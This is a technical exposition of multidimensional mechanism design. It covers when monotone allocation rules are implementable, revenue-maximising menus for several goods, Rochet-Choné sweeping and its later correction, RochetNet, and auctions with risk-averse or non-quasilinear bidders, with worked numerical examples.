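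Checking pairs of types would be enough if, along every segment, the difference in value between any two outcomes moved in only one direction. In the example, the difference falls and then rises, since C is worth 2 more than A at t = 0, 1 more at t = 1/3, and 2 more at t = 2/3. Kartik and Kleiner reach the same sufficient condition by requiring that the types who prefer one option to another form a convex set. If this holds for every pair of allocations at all prices, the difference in value cannot fall and then rise along a segment, or rise and then fall. They describe the result as a many-dimensional version of the familiar single-crossing argument.

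### Type sets with holes

If the set of value lists is not convex, it may have a hole, and there may then be no prices that make a weakly monotone rule truthful around the hole. Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy (2021), in *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?*, give an example with three outcomes, A, B and C, in which the possible types are the points on the edges of a triangle. Its corners are the value lists (0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0), and each edge gets a different outcome. The edges for A and B meet at the first corner, where B is worth 1 more than A, so B must cost 1 more than A. Similarly, C must cost 1 more than B at the second corner, and A must cost 1 more than C at the third. No prices satisfy all three requirements, although the rule is weakly monotone. By Saks and Yu's theorem, no extension of the rule to the inside of the triangle with finitely many outcomes is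 weakly monotone.

In *Monotonicity and Implementability*, Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues use such holes to show that Saks and Yu's assumption is close to necessary. If a set of value lists has at least two dimensions and its closure is not convex, some weakly monotone rule with finitely many lotteries is not implementable. This theorem allows lotteries that sometimes produce none of the outcomes. If they must always produce one, the same condition applies to the lists after we subtract each list's average from its entries.

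Non-convexity is less of a problem for rules without lotteries. Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy prove that weak monotonicity is sufficient for such rules in an important non-convex case, *gross substitutes*. Goods are gross substitutes for a buyer if a rise in some prices never makes the buyer give up a good whose price has not changed. These preferences do not form a convex set. For example, one buyer may value the first and second of three goods at 1 each but have no use for both, and value the third at 1 in addition. Another may have no use for both the second and third goods, valued at 1 each, and value the first at 1 in addition. Both buyers' valuations satisfy the condition, but the average of the two does not.

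The average of their values violates the gross substitutes condition. It makes each good worth 1 alone, the first and third together worth 2, either of the other pairs worth 1.5, and all three worth 2. At prices of 0.7, 0.45 and 0.7, a buyer with these values chooses the first and third goods, for a payoff of 0.6. If the price of the first rises to 0.8, that pair yields only 0.5, so the buyer switches to the second good alone, for 0.55, and gives up the third good although its price has not changed.

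Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy's general theorem requires, roughly, that the set of types have no holes of the kind in the triangle, that the types assigned each outcome form a connected region, and that if no type gains by posing as one in a neighbouring region, no type gains from any other lie. These conditions hold if every region contains, or has on its boundary, a type that can be joined to every other type by a straight segment within the set of types.

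With gross substitutes, additive buyers, who value a bundle at the sum of its parts, play this role. Averaging any buyer's values with additive ones has the same effect on demand as changing the prices, so every buyer on the segment between them also satisfies gross substitutes. For any bundle the rule assigns, the types who get it include an additive buyer who values the objects in the bundle very highly and strongly dislikes all others. The theorem extends to some goods that are complements across two groups, such as left and right shoes. It does not extend to lotteries, since Ashlagi and colleagues name gross substitutes as one of the domains where their counterexamples apply.

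## Several dimensions: finding the mechanism with the highest revenue

A seller with several goods can still search over value functions, because every non-negative convex function with feasible slopes comes from a truthful mechanism. Write ∇U(t) for the list of slopes of U at t, one for each good. A buyer of type t gets the allocation ∇U(t) and pays t·∇U(t) − U(t). The seller's problem, as Rochet writes it, is therefore to maximise

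the average of t·∇U(t) − U(t)

over all convex functions U that are never negative and whose slopes lie between 0 and 1. With one good, virtual values solve this problem. With two goods, nobody has found a general formula that does the same.

### Why virtual values do not carry over

Rochet and Choné (1998), in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, give two reasons. First, an arbitrary allocation rule need not consist of the slopes of any function U, as the last section showed. Second, there are infinitely many ways to calculate the buyers' rents. With one good, the only route from the lowest type to t passes through all the types in between. With two goods, we can add up the slopes of U along any path to t, and each path gives a different formula for revenue.

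Suppose a buyer's values for two goods are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If we calculate rents along horizontal lines, revenue is the average of

(2t₁ − 1)·x₁ + t₂·x₂,

minus the average rent of buyers with t₁ = 0. Maximising this type by type would mean selling the first good to everyone with t₁ above 1/2 and charging all buyers their full value for the second, for revenue of 0.75. If we instead calculate rents along straight lines from the type (0, 0), revenue is the average of

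(t₁x₁ + t₂x₂)·(3/2 − 1/(2m²)),

where m is the larger of the two values. Maximising this expression would mean giving both goods to everyone with m above 0.577, for revenue of 0.577.

The two formulas agree for every truthful mechanism, but neither of these allocation rules is truthful, so 0.75 and 0.577 are only upper bounds. According to Rochet and Choné, the difficulty is that a seller of two goods does not know in advance which neighbouring type a buyer will most want to imitate, whereas a seller of one good knows that buyers are tempted to imitate slightly lower types.

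### Two goods with uniform values

We can still remove the slopes from the revenue formula without choosing a path. Integrating t₁ times the first slope by parts along each horizontal line, and t₂ times the second along each vertical line, gives

revenue = (the integral of U along the top and right edges of the square) − 3·(the integral of U over the square).

This is the two-good version of the earlier formula U(1) − 2∫U. The seller wants U to be high where one of the values is 1 and low elsewhere.

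Suppose a menu offers either good alone at a price p and both together at a price b. If the seller raises one option's price by a small amount ε, U falls by ε for all types who buy it. Revenue then changes by ε times the difference between three times the area of their region and the length of top and right edge that the region contains. At the best prices, these two quantities must be equal. Kash and Frongillo, in *Optimal Auctions with Restricted Allocations*, explain this balance as the first-order condition for an option's price.

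The types who buy only the first good form a rectangle of width 1 − p that touches the right edge along its full height, so 3(1 − p) = 1 and p = 2/3. The whole square has area 1 and contains 2 units of top and right edge, so the balance leaves an area of 1/3 for types who buy nothing. This requires b = (4 − √2)/3, or about 0.862. The value function is

U(t) = max(0, t₁ − 2/3, t₂ − 2/3, t₁ + t₂ − 0.862).

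| Menu | Best prices | Share of buyers who get nothing | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each good separately | 0.5 each | 1/4 | 0.500 |
| Bundle only | 0.816 | 1/3 | 0.544 |
| Single goods and bundle | 0.667 for one, 0.862 for both | 1/3 | 0.549 |

The bundle earns more than selling the goods separately because a buyer's total value varies less, relative to its average, than the value of each good. Also offering each good on its own brings in some buyers who want only one of them.

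### A proof that no other menu earns more

The balance conditions only show that the prices are right for this type of menu. To show that no other mechanism earns more, we need an upper bound on revenue. With one good, we can get this bound by pairing types. Revenue is U(1) − 2∫U, so type 1 has a weight of 1, and the other types have negative weight with density 2. We pair the weight at 1 with the negative weight between 1/2 and 1. Since U has slope at most 1, U(1) − U(t) is at most 1 − t, and the pairs contribute at most 2·∫(1 − t) dt from 1/2 to 1, which is 1/4. The remaining negative weight cannot increase revenue because U is never negative. No mechanism therefore earns more than 1/4, which is what a price of 1/2 earns.

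The same argument works for two goods. In the region where buyers choose only the first good, we pair each point on the right edge with the points directly to its left. We pair points vertically in the same way for the second good. In the region where buyers choose the bundle, the positive and negative weights also balance, and we can pair every interior point with edge points where both values are at least as high. Between a point y and such an edge point z, U rises by at most (z₁ − y₁) + (z₂ − y₂). The value function above reaches all these bounds and is zero for all unpaired types, so no other mechanism earns more than 0.549.

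Daskalakis and co-authors proved that, for well-behaved distributions, the lowest bound of this kind equals the highest revenue. In general, the bound requires one more step. Before pairing, we can spread positive weight out around its mean, because this can only raise the weighted total of a convex function. Kash and Frongillo extended the theorem to sellers who face extra restrictions, such as those who can deliver only one of two goods or cannot use lotteries.

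### Exclusion, lotteries and infinite menus

If values for a single good are uniformly distributed between 5 and 6, the best price is 5 and everyone buys. Two such goods sold separately bring in 10. Selling them as a bundle for 10 + ε excludes only the buyers whose total value is below that price, a share of ε²/2. The seller loses about 10 on each of them but gains ε on everyone else, so a small enough increase raises revenue. The best bundle price is about 10.10, which excludes 0.5% of buyers and earns 10.05. Rochet credits this argument to Armstrong, who showed in 1996 that a seller of several goods typically excludes some buyers.

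Lotteries can also increase revenue, although a seller of one good to one buyer never needs them. Rochet reports Pavlov's complete solution for two goods with values uniformly distributed between c and c + 1. For small positive c, the best menu offers both goods for certain, or one good for certain with a chance α of the other. Rochet gives the upper limit for this case as c = 0.77, which appears to be a misprint. The first-order conditions imply that α reaches 1 when c is about 0.077, and for larger c the seller offers only the bundle.

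If c is 0.05, for example, both goods together cost 0.901, and one good with a 68% chance of the other costs 0.823. This menu earns 0.6129, while the best menu without lotteries sells only the bundle and earns 0.6123. A buyer who values the uncertain good at 0.1 loses little by accepting a 68% chance of it, but one who values it at 0.8 would lose about 0.25 and so prefers to pay 0.078 more for certainty. The lottery therefore attracts buyers who want mainly one good, without giving a large discount to those who want both.

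The gain in this example is tiny, and for some other distributions the best menu has no lotteries. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias proved that, for up to six goods with values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the seller does best by setting a fixed price for each bundle size. They conjecture that this holds for any number of goods. But Daskalakis and co-authors showed in 2017 that the best menu for two goods may need infinitely many options when their values follow certain beta distributions, which are smooth distributions on the interval from 0 to 1.

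### Extreme points with several goods

With one buyer and one good, the only extreme points are posted prices and never selling. With several goods, some extreme point still maximises revenue, but there are far more extreme points.

To see why, suppose U is the average of two other feasible value functions, V and W. Wherever U is affine, V and W must be affine too, so they can bend only where U bends. With one good, U bends at separate points, and V can bend more than U at one point and less at another. With two goods, U bends along creases, and the change in gradient across a crease is perpendicular to it. Where three creases meet, the three changes around the meeting point must sum to zero, which fixes their proportions. If V bends 10% more than U along one crease, it must bend 10% more along the other two.

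In the lottery menu for c = 0.05, three creases meet at each of two points, and one crease joins those points. The ratio of V's bend to U's must therefore be the same at every crease. Under V, as under U, the lowest types must get nothing and the highest types must get both goods, so the ratio is 1 and V equals U. The menu is thus an extreme point even though it contains lotteries.

Lahr and Niemeyer (2024), in *Extreme Points in Multi-Dimensional Screening*, show how general this is, using a branch of geometry that studies which convex shapes are sums of others. They prove that when a seller has two or more goods, any truthful mechanism that buyers are willing to join can be turned into the only optimal mechanism for some distribution of values by a slight change that leaves nearly all types with nearly the same allocation and payment. With one good, only posted prices can be uniquely optimal.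 Yang and Yang (2025), in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*, relate the difference to convexity. The set of functions that only have to be monotone in several variables has simple extreme points, which jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of some region, whereas the set of convex functions that arises here has extreme points that are dense in it.

Lahr and Niemeyer conclude that if an observer does not know the seller's beliefs about buyers, the theory makes almost no testable predictions about the menu. It also gives little guidance to a seller who is unsure of the distribution. But their theorem does not measure how much a seller loses by using a simpler menu. In the uniform example, selling only the bundle earns 99% of the maximum revenue.

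The theorem also helps explain a result by Hart and Reny (2015), which Rochet reports. With several goods, the seller's maximum revenue can fall when buyers' values rise. This cannot happen with one good, because the seller could keep the same price and sell at least as often. But suppose a menu offers the first good for 0.6, the second for 0.3 and both for 1.5. A buyer with values (0.9, 0.3) chooses the first good and pays 0.6. If their value for the second good rises to 0.75, they switch to the second good and pay only 0.3.

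A seller facing many such buyers would change the menu. But by Lahr and Niemeyer's theorem, a menu very close to this one is uniquely optimal for some distribution that includes all types. If a very small share of buyers moves from around the first type to around the second, each of them pays about 0.3 less. The seller can adjust the menu, but because the original was the only optimal one, the gain from doing so is negligible compared with the number of buyers moved. Maximum revenue therefore falls.

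### Searching for menus by gradient descent

Because U is a maximum of affine functions, a computer can search for high-revenue menus directly. Dütting and colleagues do this with a neural network called RochetNet. The network stores a fixed number of menu options, each with one price and a probability of receiving each good, plus the option of buying nothing. It outputs the buyer's payoff from the best option. Any parameter values define a truthful mechanism because buyers choose from a menu, so the search doesn't need to check incentives.

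To improve the menu, the computer draws a sample of types, calculates what they would pay, and adjusts the prices and probabilities in the direction that raises the average payment. This is gradient descent on negative revenue. Because a small price change either leaves a buyer's choice unchanged or switches it to another option, RochetNet replaces each choice during training with a weighted mixture of the options, giving much more weight to those with higher payoffs. In the finished mechanism, buyers choose their best option exactly.

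According to Rochet, RochetNet's results support Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias's conjecture for up to ten goods, while their proof covers up to six. The revenue of a menu found by such a search is only a lower bound on the maximum. Revenue is linear in U but not in the menu's prices and probabilities, so the search may stop at a menu that no small adjustment improves, even if another menu earns more. The pairing argument gives upper bounds on revenue, and if one of them equals the revenue of a menu found by computer, that menu is optimal.

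### Products that differ in quality

Rochet and Choné study a seller of products with several qualities, such as a car's comfort and fuel economy. Each buyer wants at most one product. A type t lists the buyer's values for a unit of each quality, and a product with qualities q costs C(q) to make. Profit is the average of

t·∇U(t) − U(t) − C(∇U(t)).

In their main example, there are two qualities, types are uniformly distributed over a square with both coordinates between a and a + 1, and C(q) is half the sum of the squared qualities. A seller who knew each buyer's type would provide q = t, so every buyer would get a different product.

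With one quality, the usual approach is to ignore monotonicity at first and iron only if necessary. Rochet and Choné try the same approach by ignoring the requirement that U be convex. For values between 2 and 3, their numerical solution excludes a set of types that is not convex, so there are two excluded types with a served type halfway between them. No menu can do this, because the halfway type's payoff from any product is the average of the other two types' payoffs, and if it gains from buying, at least one of them would too. The convexity constraint therefore binds even though the distribution is as regular as possible. Rochet and Choné show that the constraint typically binds, and that the seller usually responds by selling the same product to types with different tastes.

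They call their extension of ironing *sweeping*. As in the example with two goods, the effect on profit of a small change in U is a weighted sum over types, with positive and negative weights. Within each group of types that buys the same product, the positive and negative weights must be equal in total size, since otherwise the seller would gain by changing the product's price. They must also have the same mean type, since otherwise the seller would gain by changing the product's qualities.

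Rochet and Choné proposed a solution that divides the square into three regions. Buyers with the lowest total values get nothing. Above them is a strip in which everyone with the same total t₁ + t₂ buys the same product, with equal amounts of both qualities. All remaining buyers get individually designed products. Numerical work by Ekeland and Moreno-Bromberg in 2010 pointed to an error in this solution. *Comment on "Ironing, Sweeping and Multidimensional Screening"* (McCann and Zhang, 2023) gives a short proof that it is inconsistent.

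When a = 1, the upper boundary of the strip in the proposed solution meets the left edge of the square at (1, 1.816), and types there get one unit of each quality. On the top edge, where t₂ = 2, buyers must get two units of the second quality, because there are no higher types whose rents would give the seller a reason to reduce it. The slope of U in the t₂ direction must therefore rise from 1 to 2 over a distance of 0.184. But in the region of individual products, optimality requires the second derivatives of U in the two directions to add up to 3. Since U is convex, neither is negative, so neither exceeds 3, and the slope can rise by at most 0.55.

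The corrected solution includes another kind of pooling. McCann, Rankin and Zhang (2024), in *The Monopolist's Free Boundary Problem in the Plane*, describe how it changes with a:

- When a is 0, the seller excludes some buyers and gives all others individual products.
- When a is positive but small, there are also *targeted* pools. These are line segments of types that start at the left or bottom edge of the square, and their products depend on which quality the buyers value more.
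- When a is at least about 4.1, there are also *blunt* pools of the kind that Rochet and Choné found, in which everyone with the same total value buys the same product.

The targeted pools are necessary because the amount of the first quality must change continuously along the left edge, from 0 for excluded types to *a* for types with individual products. The pooled types get the amounts in between. When *a* = 0, there is no gap to fill. The exact value of *a* at which blunt pools appear is unknown.

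McCann and Zhang's contradiction still assumes that the slopes of U change continuously up to the edge of the square. Earlier papers claimed to prove this, but in an October 2026 revision McCann and colleagues report that the proofs do not cover the edge. Their description of the three cases assumes a slightly stronger form of smoothness, which they expect to hold on squares but have not yet proved. McCann and Zhang's *A duality and free boundary approach to adverse selection* (2023) uses a duality argument to show that any convex function satisfying the corrected equations is the unique optimum.

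### Buyers who can be ranked

Some problems with many products become manageable if buyers differ in only one way. *Screening Frontiers* (Yang 2026) allows any set of products but assumes that higher types value every product more. The seller compares the demand curves that the products would have if each were sold alone. A product is unnecessary if another's demand curve is higher at every quantity and also more elastic, meaning that demand responds more strongly to price in percentage terms. If the remaining products can be ordered so that those with higher demand have less elastic demand, they form an optimal menu.

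Suppose a software company sells a word processor and a suite that includes it. Low types value the word processor at 20 and the suite at 50, while high types value them at 60 and 100. High types value the word processor three times as much as low types do, but the suite only twice as much. Demand for the word processor is therefore lower and less elastic, and the company should sell only the suite. If the two types are equally common, this earns 50 per buyer. Selling the word processor to low types for 20 would limit the price high types would pay for the suite to 60, and the company would earn only 40 per buyer.

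If low types value the word processor at 40 instead, demand for it is more elastic than demand for the suite. The company can then charge 40 for the word processor and 80 for the suite, for an average revenue of 60 per customer.

How common each type is affects the best prices but not which products are on the menu. By contrast, Lahr and Niemeyer show that almost any menu is optimal for some distribution. Their buyers' values for different goods can vary independently, whereas Yang's buyers all lie on a single scale.

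### Values that are not linear in the type

If products have values v(x, t) that are not affine in the type, U is a maximum of curved surfaces instead of planes. Figalli and colleagues call such functions *b-convex*, writing b for a product's value. The seller maximises profit over b-convex functions that are never below the payoff from not buying. As we saw earlier, under some regularity conditions these functions form a convex set exactly when v has non-negative cross-curvature.

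The condition has an equivalent version that is easier to interpret. Fix a type s and label each product by the slopes of its value at s. Different products must have different labels. The condition is that, for every other type t, the extra value v(x, t) − v(x, s) is a convex function of the label.

To see why this is enough, suppose type s buys product x under one menu and product y under another. Take the average of the two value functions. Its slopes at s are the average of the two labels, so a mechanism that produces it must give s the product z with that label. Any other type t could imitate s under the first menu, so t's payoff there is at least s's payoff plus v(x, t) − v(x, s). The same holds under the second menu with y in place of x. So t's average payoff is at least s's average payoff plus the average of these two differences. By the condition, the average difference is at least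 v(z, t) − v(z, s). Type t therefore does not gain by claiming to be s when s gets z, so a truthful mechanism can produce the average value function.

When v is t·x, the label is x. The extra value is then (t − s)·x, which is linear in the label, so the condition only just holds.

Figalli and colleagues illustrate this with geography. A monopolist sells a service such as deliveries or waste collection at different locations. Residents can use a free central site or pay for a closer one, and their loss is half the square of the distance they travel. On flat land, the problem is equivalent to one with payoffs of the form t·x, because the squared distance splits into a product of the two locations and terms that each depend on only one of them. The condition still holds if the town lies in a rounded valley or on a hilltop, but it fails on a mountain pass, where the ground curves up in one direction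 and down in the other.

The condition makes the seller's problem convex, provided that each product would be some type's best choice if every product were priced at cost. Any local maximum of profit is then a global maximum. Figalli and colleagues show that, under a slightly stronger assumption, the best choice of products is unique and changes only gradually when values, costs or the distribution of types change. They conjecture that the pooling Rochet and Choné discovered survives small changes in v that preserve the condition, but not small changes in general.

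## Preferences that are not linear in money

Myerson's payoff t·x − p is affine in the type t, because it is a straight line in t when the allocation x and payment p are fixed. It is also quasilinear, because each extra unit of payment lowers the payoff by the same amount, however much the bidder has already paid. A payoff can have either property without the other.

| | Quasilinear | Not quasilinear |
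|---|---|---|
| Affine in the type | t·x − p, Myerson's bidder | t·x − p², where each further unit of payment hurts more |
| Not affine in the type | t·x + t²·y − p, the buyer of a basic product x and an upgrade y | x·ln(1 + t − p), a risk-averse bidder who pays only on winning |

The value function U is a maximum of affine functions when payoffs are affine in the type. If payoffs are also quasilinear, the designer can add the same constant to every payment without changing anyone's choice, and revenue equals the total value of the allocation minus the participants' payoffs.

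### When paying gets harder

Greenwald, Oyakawa and Syrgkanis (2017), in *Simple vs Optimal Mechanisms in Auctions with Convex Payments*, study bidders with the payoff t·x − c(p), where c is an increasing convex function. For example, a bidder who must borrow may face an interest rate that rises with the size of the loan. Myerson's proof still works with c(p) in place of p. A rule is implementable if and only if the chance of winning never falls as t rises, and the envelope formula then fixes the average of c(p) for each report, but not the average of p.

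Since the seller receives p, revenue equivalence fails. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, c(p) = p², and the higher value wins. If the lowest type gets nothing, the average of p² for type t is t²/2 in every such auction. The seller can collect it in several ways:

- The winner pays √r, where r is the rival's value. Revenue is 0.533.
- The winner pays √(t/2), where t is the winner's own value. Revenue is 0.566.
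- Both bidders pay t/√2, whether they win or lose. Revenue is 0.707.

Because c is convex, a varying payment is worse for bidders than a fixed payment with the same average. Greenwald and colleagues show that the best auction therefore charges each type a fixed amount, regardless of what the other bidders report or who wins.

The seller also gains by spreading the allocation over many bidders. Suppose 100 of 10,000 bidders have a value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0.99. If the seller divides the good equally among the 100, each gets a share of 1/100 and pays at most 1/10, so revenue is at most 10. If all 10,000 get equal shares, each pays about 1/100, and revenue is almost 100. Selling only to the bidders with the highest values can therefore lose most of the revenue.

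The optimal auction has no known formula, but it can be computed by convex optimisation. Greenwald and colleagues look for simple substitutes when c(p) = pᵈ with d at least 2, and when f(t)/(1 − F(t)) never falls. Dividing the good equally among all bidders above the median value earns at least 42% of the maximum revenue when there are many bidders. A seller who knows neither d nor the distribution can divide the good among the top quarter of bidders and make everyone pay their bid, but this guarantees only 1/16 of the maximum. In experiments with more than four bidders, the auctions with such guarantees earned at least 80% of the maximum on average.

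### A risk-averse bidder who pays only on winning

Suppose a bidder wins with probability x, pays p only on winning, and has the payoff

x·(1 − e^(−(t − p))).

Each additional unit of gain adds less to this payoff, so the bidder is risk averse. If we measure the type as s = −e^(−t), the payoff becomes x + s·x·e^p, which is affine in s. U is therefore convex in s, but its slope x·e^p depends on the payment as well as the allocation, so it is not obvious that monotonicity of x is still the test.

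It still is. Multiplying the payoff by e^t changes none of a type's choices, because e^t is a fixed positive number for each type. The result is

e^t·x − x·e^p,

which is Myerson's form with e^t as the type and x·e^p as the payment. A rule in which only winners pay is therefore implementable if and only if x never falls, and the formula fixes the average of e^p over the cases in which the bidder wins.

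Bidders' payoffs then follow from the allocation, as they do under risk neutrality. Matthews (1987), in *Comparing Auctions for Risk Averse Buyers*, found that bidders with constant absolute risk aversion, as here, are indifferent between first-price and second-price auctions if values are private and independent. The seller earns more on average from the first-price auction. With two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, type t bids ln((e^t − 1)/t) in the first-price auction, so the highest type bids 0.541 instead of the risk-neutral 0.5. Expected revenue is 0.354, compared with 1/3 in the second-price auction. The price a given type pays on winning is certain in the first-price auction but depends on the rival in the second-price auction, and bidders give up some money for that certainty. Matthews also found that bidders whose absolute risk aversion falls as they get richer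 prefer the second-price auction.

Monotonicity of x stops being the test once losers also pay or receive money. If a loser pays l, the payoff is

1 − e^(−t)·x·e^p − (1 − x)·e^l,

and now x·e^p must rise with the type, while x may fall. Suppose a seller offers a 60% chance of winning at a price of 0.5 on winning, and also a 50% chance at a price of 1.2, with 1 as compensation for losing. Types between 0.5 and about 1.13 choose the 60% chance, and higher types choose the 50% chance. High types have more to lose by not winning, so they accept a lower chance in return for insurance.

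### Other kinds of risk aversion

Multiplying by a function of the type does not help with most other concave utilities. For example, if utility is x·√(t − p), buying with certainty (x = 1) at prices of 0, 1 and 2 gives payoffs of √t, √(t − 1) and √(t − 2). If multiplying these payoffs by a function of t made them all affine in a single function of t, one of them would be a fixed weighted sum of the other two. No such sum exists, because the slope of √(t − 2) grows without limit as t falls towards 2, while the slopes of the other two stay bounded.

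Square-root utility can be handled differently, by squaring the payoff, provided each report leads to a single price on winning. This gives t·x² − x²·p, which is Myerson's form with x² as the allocation. In a first-price auction with two bidders and values uniformly distributed on [0, 1], each bidder therefore bids two thirds of their value, and expected revenue is 4/9. This method fails if the price also depends on rivals' reports, because the square of an average is not the average of the squares. For a utility such as ln(1 + t − p), neither rescaling nor taking powers makes the payoff affine.

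Part of Myerson's result still holds for every increasing concave utility u with u(0) = 0. When each report leads to one price and only winners pay, a truthful rule never gives a higher type a lower chance of winning. This is because u(t − p) grows by a larger percentage at a high price than at a low one as t rises, so higher types are more willing to accept a higher price for a better chance. The envelope formula also holds, but the slope of U is now x·u′(t − p), which depends on the price p, so finding the prices requires solving a differential equation instead of just integrating x.

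Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Optimal Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers*, characterised the revenue-maximising auction for risk-averse bidders. Gershkov, Moldovanu and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Auctions*, write that Maskin and Riley identified a conflict between two aims. The seller would like to insure bidders, because they will pay to avoid risk, but would also like to expose some of them to risk, because it makes posing as low types less attractive to high types. Maskin and Riley proved that under very general conditions a second-price auction is not optimal, and that a first-price auction earns more.

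Full insurance is not generally optimal either. Suppose a bidder's payoff is u(t − p) on winning and u(−p) on losing, and the seller sets payments so that an honest bidder is equally well off winning or losing. A bidder who lies slightly then faces a small gamble, and a bidder with a smooth utility function is almost risk neutral towards small gambles. Insured bidders' payoffs, measured in money, therefore rise with their type at the rate Q(t), just as they do for risk-neutral bidders, and the seller earns no more than from the best second-price auction.

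### When full insurance is optimal

Gershkov and colleagues argue that expected utility theory is a poor guide to auctions with small or moderate stakes. At plausible levels of risk aversion, it predicts that people are close to risk neutral over such stakes, but field and laboratory evidence shows otherwise. Gershkov and colleagues instead assume *constant risk aversion*, which means that adding the same amount to every outcome of two gambles, or multiplying every outcome by the same positive number, never changes which gamble a bidder prefers. Only risk-neutral people satisfy both requirements within expected utility theory, but many people whose preferences fall outside the theory also satisfy them, including those who give too much weight to bad outcomes.

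Let g(q) be the certain amount that a bidder values as much as a chance q of winning 1. If g(q) = q², an even chance of 100 is worth 25, and an even chance of 1 is worth 0.25. Risk aversion does not fade as the stakes shrink, which reverses the result about insurance. In any truthful mechanism, the seller can replace what honest bidders face with its certain equivalent and keep what they would give up for certainty. Lying becomes no more attractive, because a liar still faces a gamble. The seller can therefore look for the best auction among mechanisms that fully insure honest bidders, which means compensating losers.

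In such a mechanism, a bidder of type t who claims to be slightly lower, at t − δ, gets that type's certain payoff plus a chance Q of gaining δ. The chance is worth δ·g(Q). A bidder who claims to be slightly higher takes on a chance Q of losing δ, which costs δ·(1 − g(1 − Q)). Honesty therefore requires

g(Q(t)) ≤ U′(t) ≤ 1 − g(1 − Q(t)),

where U is measured in money. With g(q) = q² and Q = 1/2, the slope can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. As with the kinked payoffs considered earlier, the allocation fixes a range of payments instead of a single formula. The seller prefers the lowest slope, which gives the average revenue from a bidder as the average of

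t·Q(t) − g(Q(t))·(1 − F(t))/f(t),

if the lowest type gets nothing.

For one buyer with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1 and g(q) = q², this expression is largest at Q(t) = t/(2(1 − t)) for types up to 2/3, and at Q(t) = 1 for higher types. A buyer with a value of 0.5 wins half the time, pays 0.472 after winning and receives 0.028 after losing. Types above 2/3 always get the object and pay 0.549. A risk-neutral buyer would face a posted price of 0.5 and no lottery.

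The lotteries let the seller charge the higher price because they insure only buyers who report their values truthfully. A buyer with a value of 0.8 who claimed 0.5 would get 0.028 plus an even chance of a further 0.3, a chance worth only 0.075 to them. Telling the truth gives them 0.251. The seller earns about 0.275, which is the maximum, while a posted price of 0.5 earns 0.25, or 91% of that.

With several bidders, Gershkov and colleagues solve the problem under a condition that generalises monotone virtual values. Intermediate types again face random allocations, and the object does not always go to the bidder who values it most. Revenue rises as bidders become more risk averse.

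### Duality without quasilinearity

Nöldeke and Samuelson (2018), in *The Implementation Duality*, develop a general theory for payoffs f(x, p, t) that need be neither affine in t nor quasilinear. They assume that f is continuous and falls as p rises, that the sets of types and allocations are compact, and that for any type and allocation some payment produces any given payoff level. (The bidders who pay only on winning violate this last assumption, since a bidder with no chance of winning gets zero at every price.)

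With payoffs t·x − p, the value function and the price list determine each other through the convex conjugate. Nöldeke and Samuelson replace it with two maps:

- From a price list p(x) to a value function, where U(t) is the highest payoff type t can get from the list.
- From a value function U to a price list, where p(x) is the most that any type could pay for x and still get the payoff U(t).

These maps form a *Galois connection*. For any value function U and any price list, U is at least as high as the value function that the list produces if and only if the list is at least as high as the price list that U produces. Both statements mean that no type t can get more than U(t) from any item on the list. Some price list therefore produces U if and only if going from U to prices and back returns U.

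An allocation rule is implementable if and only if some U and some price list produce each other and each type t gets U(t) from its assigned allocation at the listed price. Cyclic monotonicity can be checked without prices, but checking this condition requires finding them. Nöldeke and Samuelson explain that implementability generally cannot be tested from the allocation rule alone, because it may depend on the overall level of payments.

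Suppose a landlord has plain flats and flats with a garden. A retired couple would pay 100 a month extra for a garden at any rent. A family would pay 150 extra if a plain flat costs 500, but only 50 extra if it costs 1,000, with the amount falling steadily in between. The landlord wants families to have the gardens. Charging extra for a garden can achieve this if a plain flat costs 750 or less, since a family will then pay at least as much extra as a couple. At higher rents, any extra charge low enough to attract the family would also attract the couple.

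If both tenants would accept a plain flat at 1,000, neither participation constraint binds at a rent of 750, yet the landlord cannot raise all rents without losing the preferred allocation. This could not happen under quasilinearity, because adding a constant to every payment leaves incentives unchanged. Nöldeke and Samuelson show that participation still binds for some type if the seller's payoff does not depend directly on who gets what. It also binds if every implementable rule remains implementable at any payoff level chosen for any one type. Payoffs of the form t·x − c(p) meet this second condition when c takes every real value, so participation binds for some type, as it does under quasilinearity.

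### Increasing allocations

Under single crossing, the allocation alone is again enough to test whether a rule is implementable. Without quasilinearity, single crossing has to hold at all prices. If a type is willing to pay the extra price of a larger allocation, every higher type must strictly prefer to do so. The landlord's tenants violate this condition, because which of them will pay more for a garden depends on the rent. Nöldeke and Samuelson prove that when types and allocations are both numbers from closed intervals and strict single crossing holds, a rule is implementable if and only if it is increasing.

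Sinander extends the positive half of this result to allocations that are not numbers, such as bundles of goods or information. The set of allocations must have a suitable order without gaps, and payoffs must change with the type at a bounded rate. The proof starts by choosing payments that satisfy

f(x(t), p(t), t) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵗ g(x(z), p(z), z) dz,

where g is again the direct effect of the type on the payoff. By the converse envelope theorem, these payments rule out gains from small lies, and a version of single crossing then rules out gains from large ones. The argument needs continuous allocation rules, so Sinander approximates rules that jump by continuous ones.

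This more general result does not give an explicit payment formula. In the quasilinear case, g does not depend on p, so the allocation alone determines the right-hand side. In the general case, payments appear on both sides, and Sinander has to prove that a solution exists.

### Income effects

The family's willingness to pay for a garden falls as its rent rises. Economists call this an income effect. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2020), in *Mechanism design without quasilinearity*, study such preferences with finitely many alternatives and no lotteries, and require truth-telling to be a dominant strategy. Preferences have a *positive income effect* if a person who is indifferent among several options at given prices would choose the most expensive one after every price fell by the same amount.

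Their results need a rich set of possible preferences. When everyone agrees on how to rank the alternatives at equal prices, the set of all preferences with positive income effects is rich enough. So is a set of preferences that are all arbitrarily close to quasilinear, but the set of quasilinear preferences alone is not rich enough.

Under this assumption, a mechanism is truthful if and only if it has two properties. First, types that get the same alternative pay the same price. Second, if type s gets alternative b at price q while type t gets alternative a, then t must be willing to pay at least as much as s to have a instead of b at price q. In the quasilinear case, this comparison does not depend on q, so the second property reduces to weak monotonicity of the allocation rule. With income effects, the comparison can depend on q, so the condition involves prices as well as the allocation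 rule.

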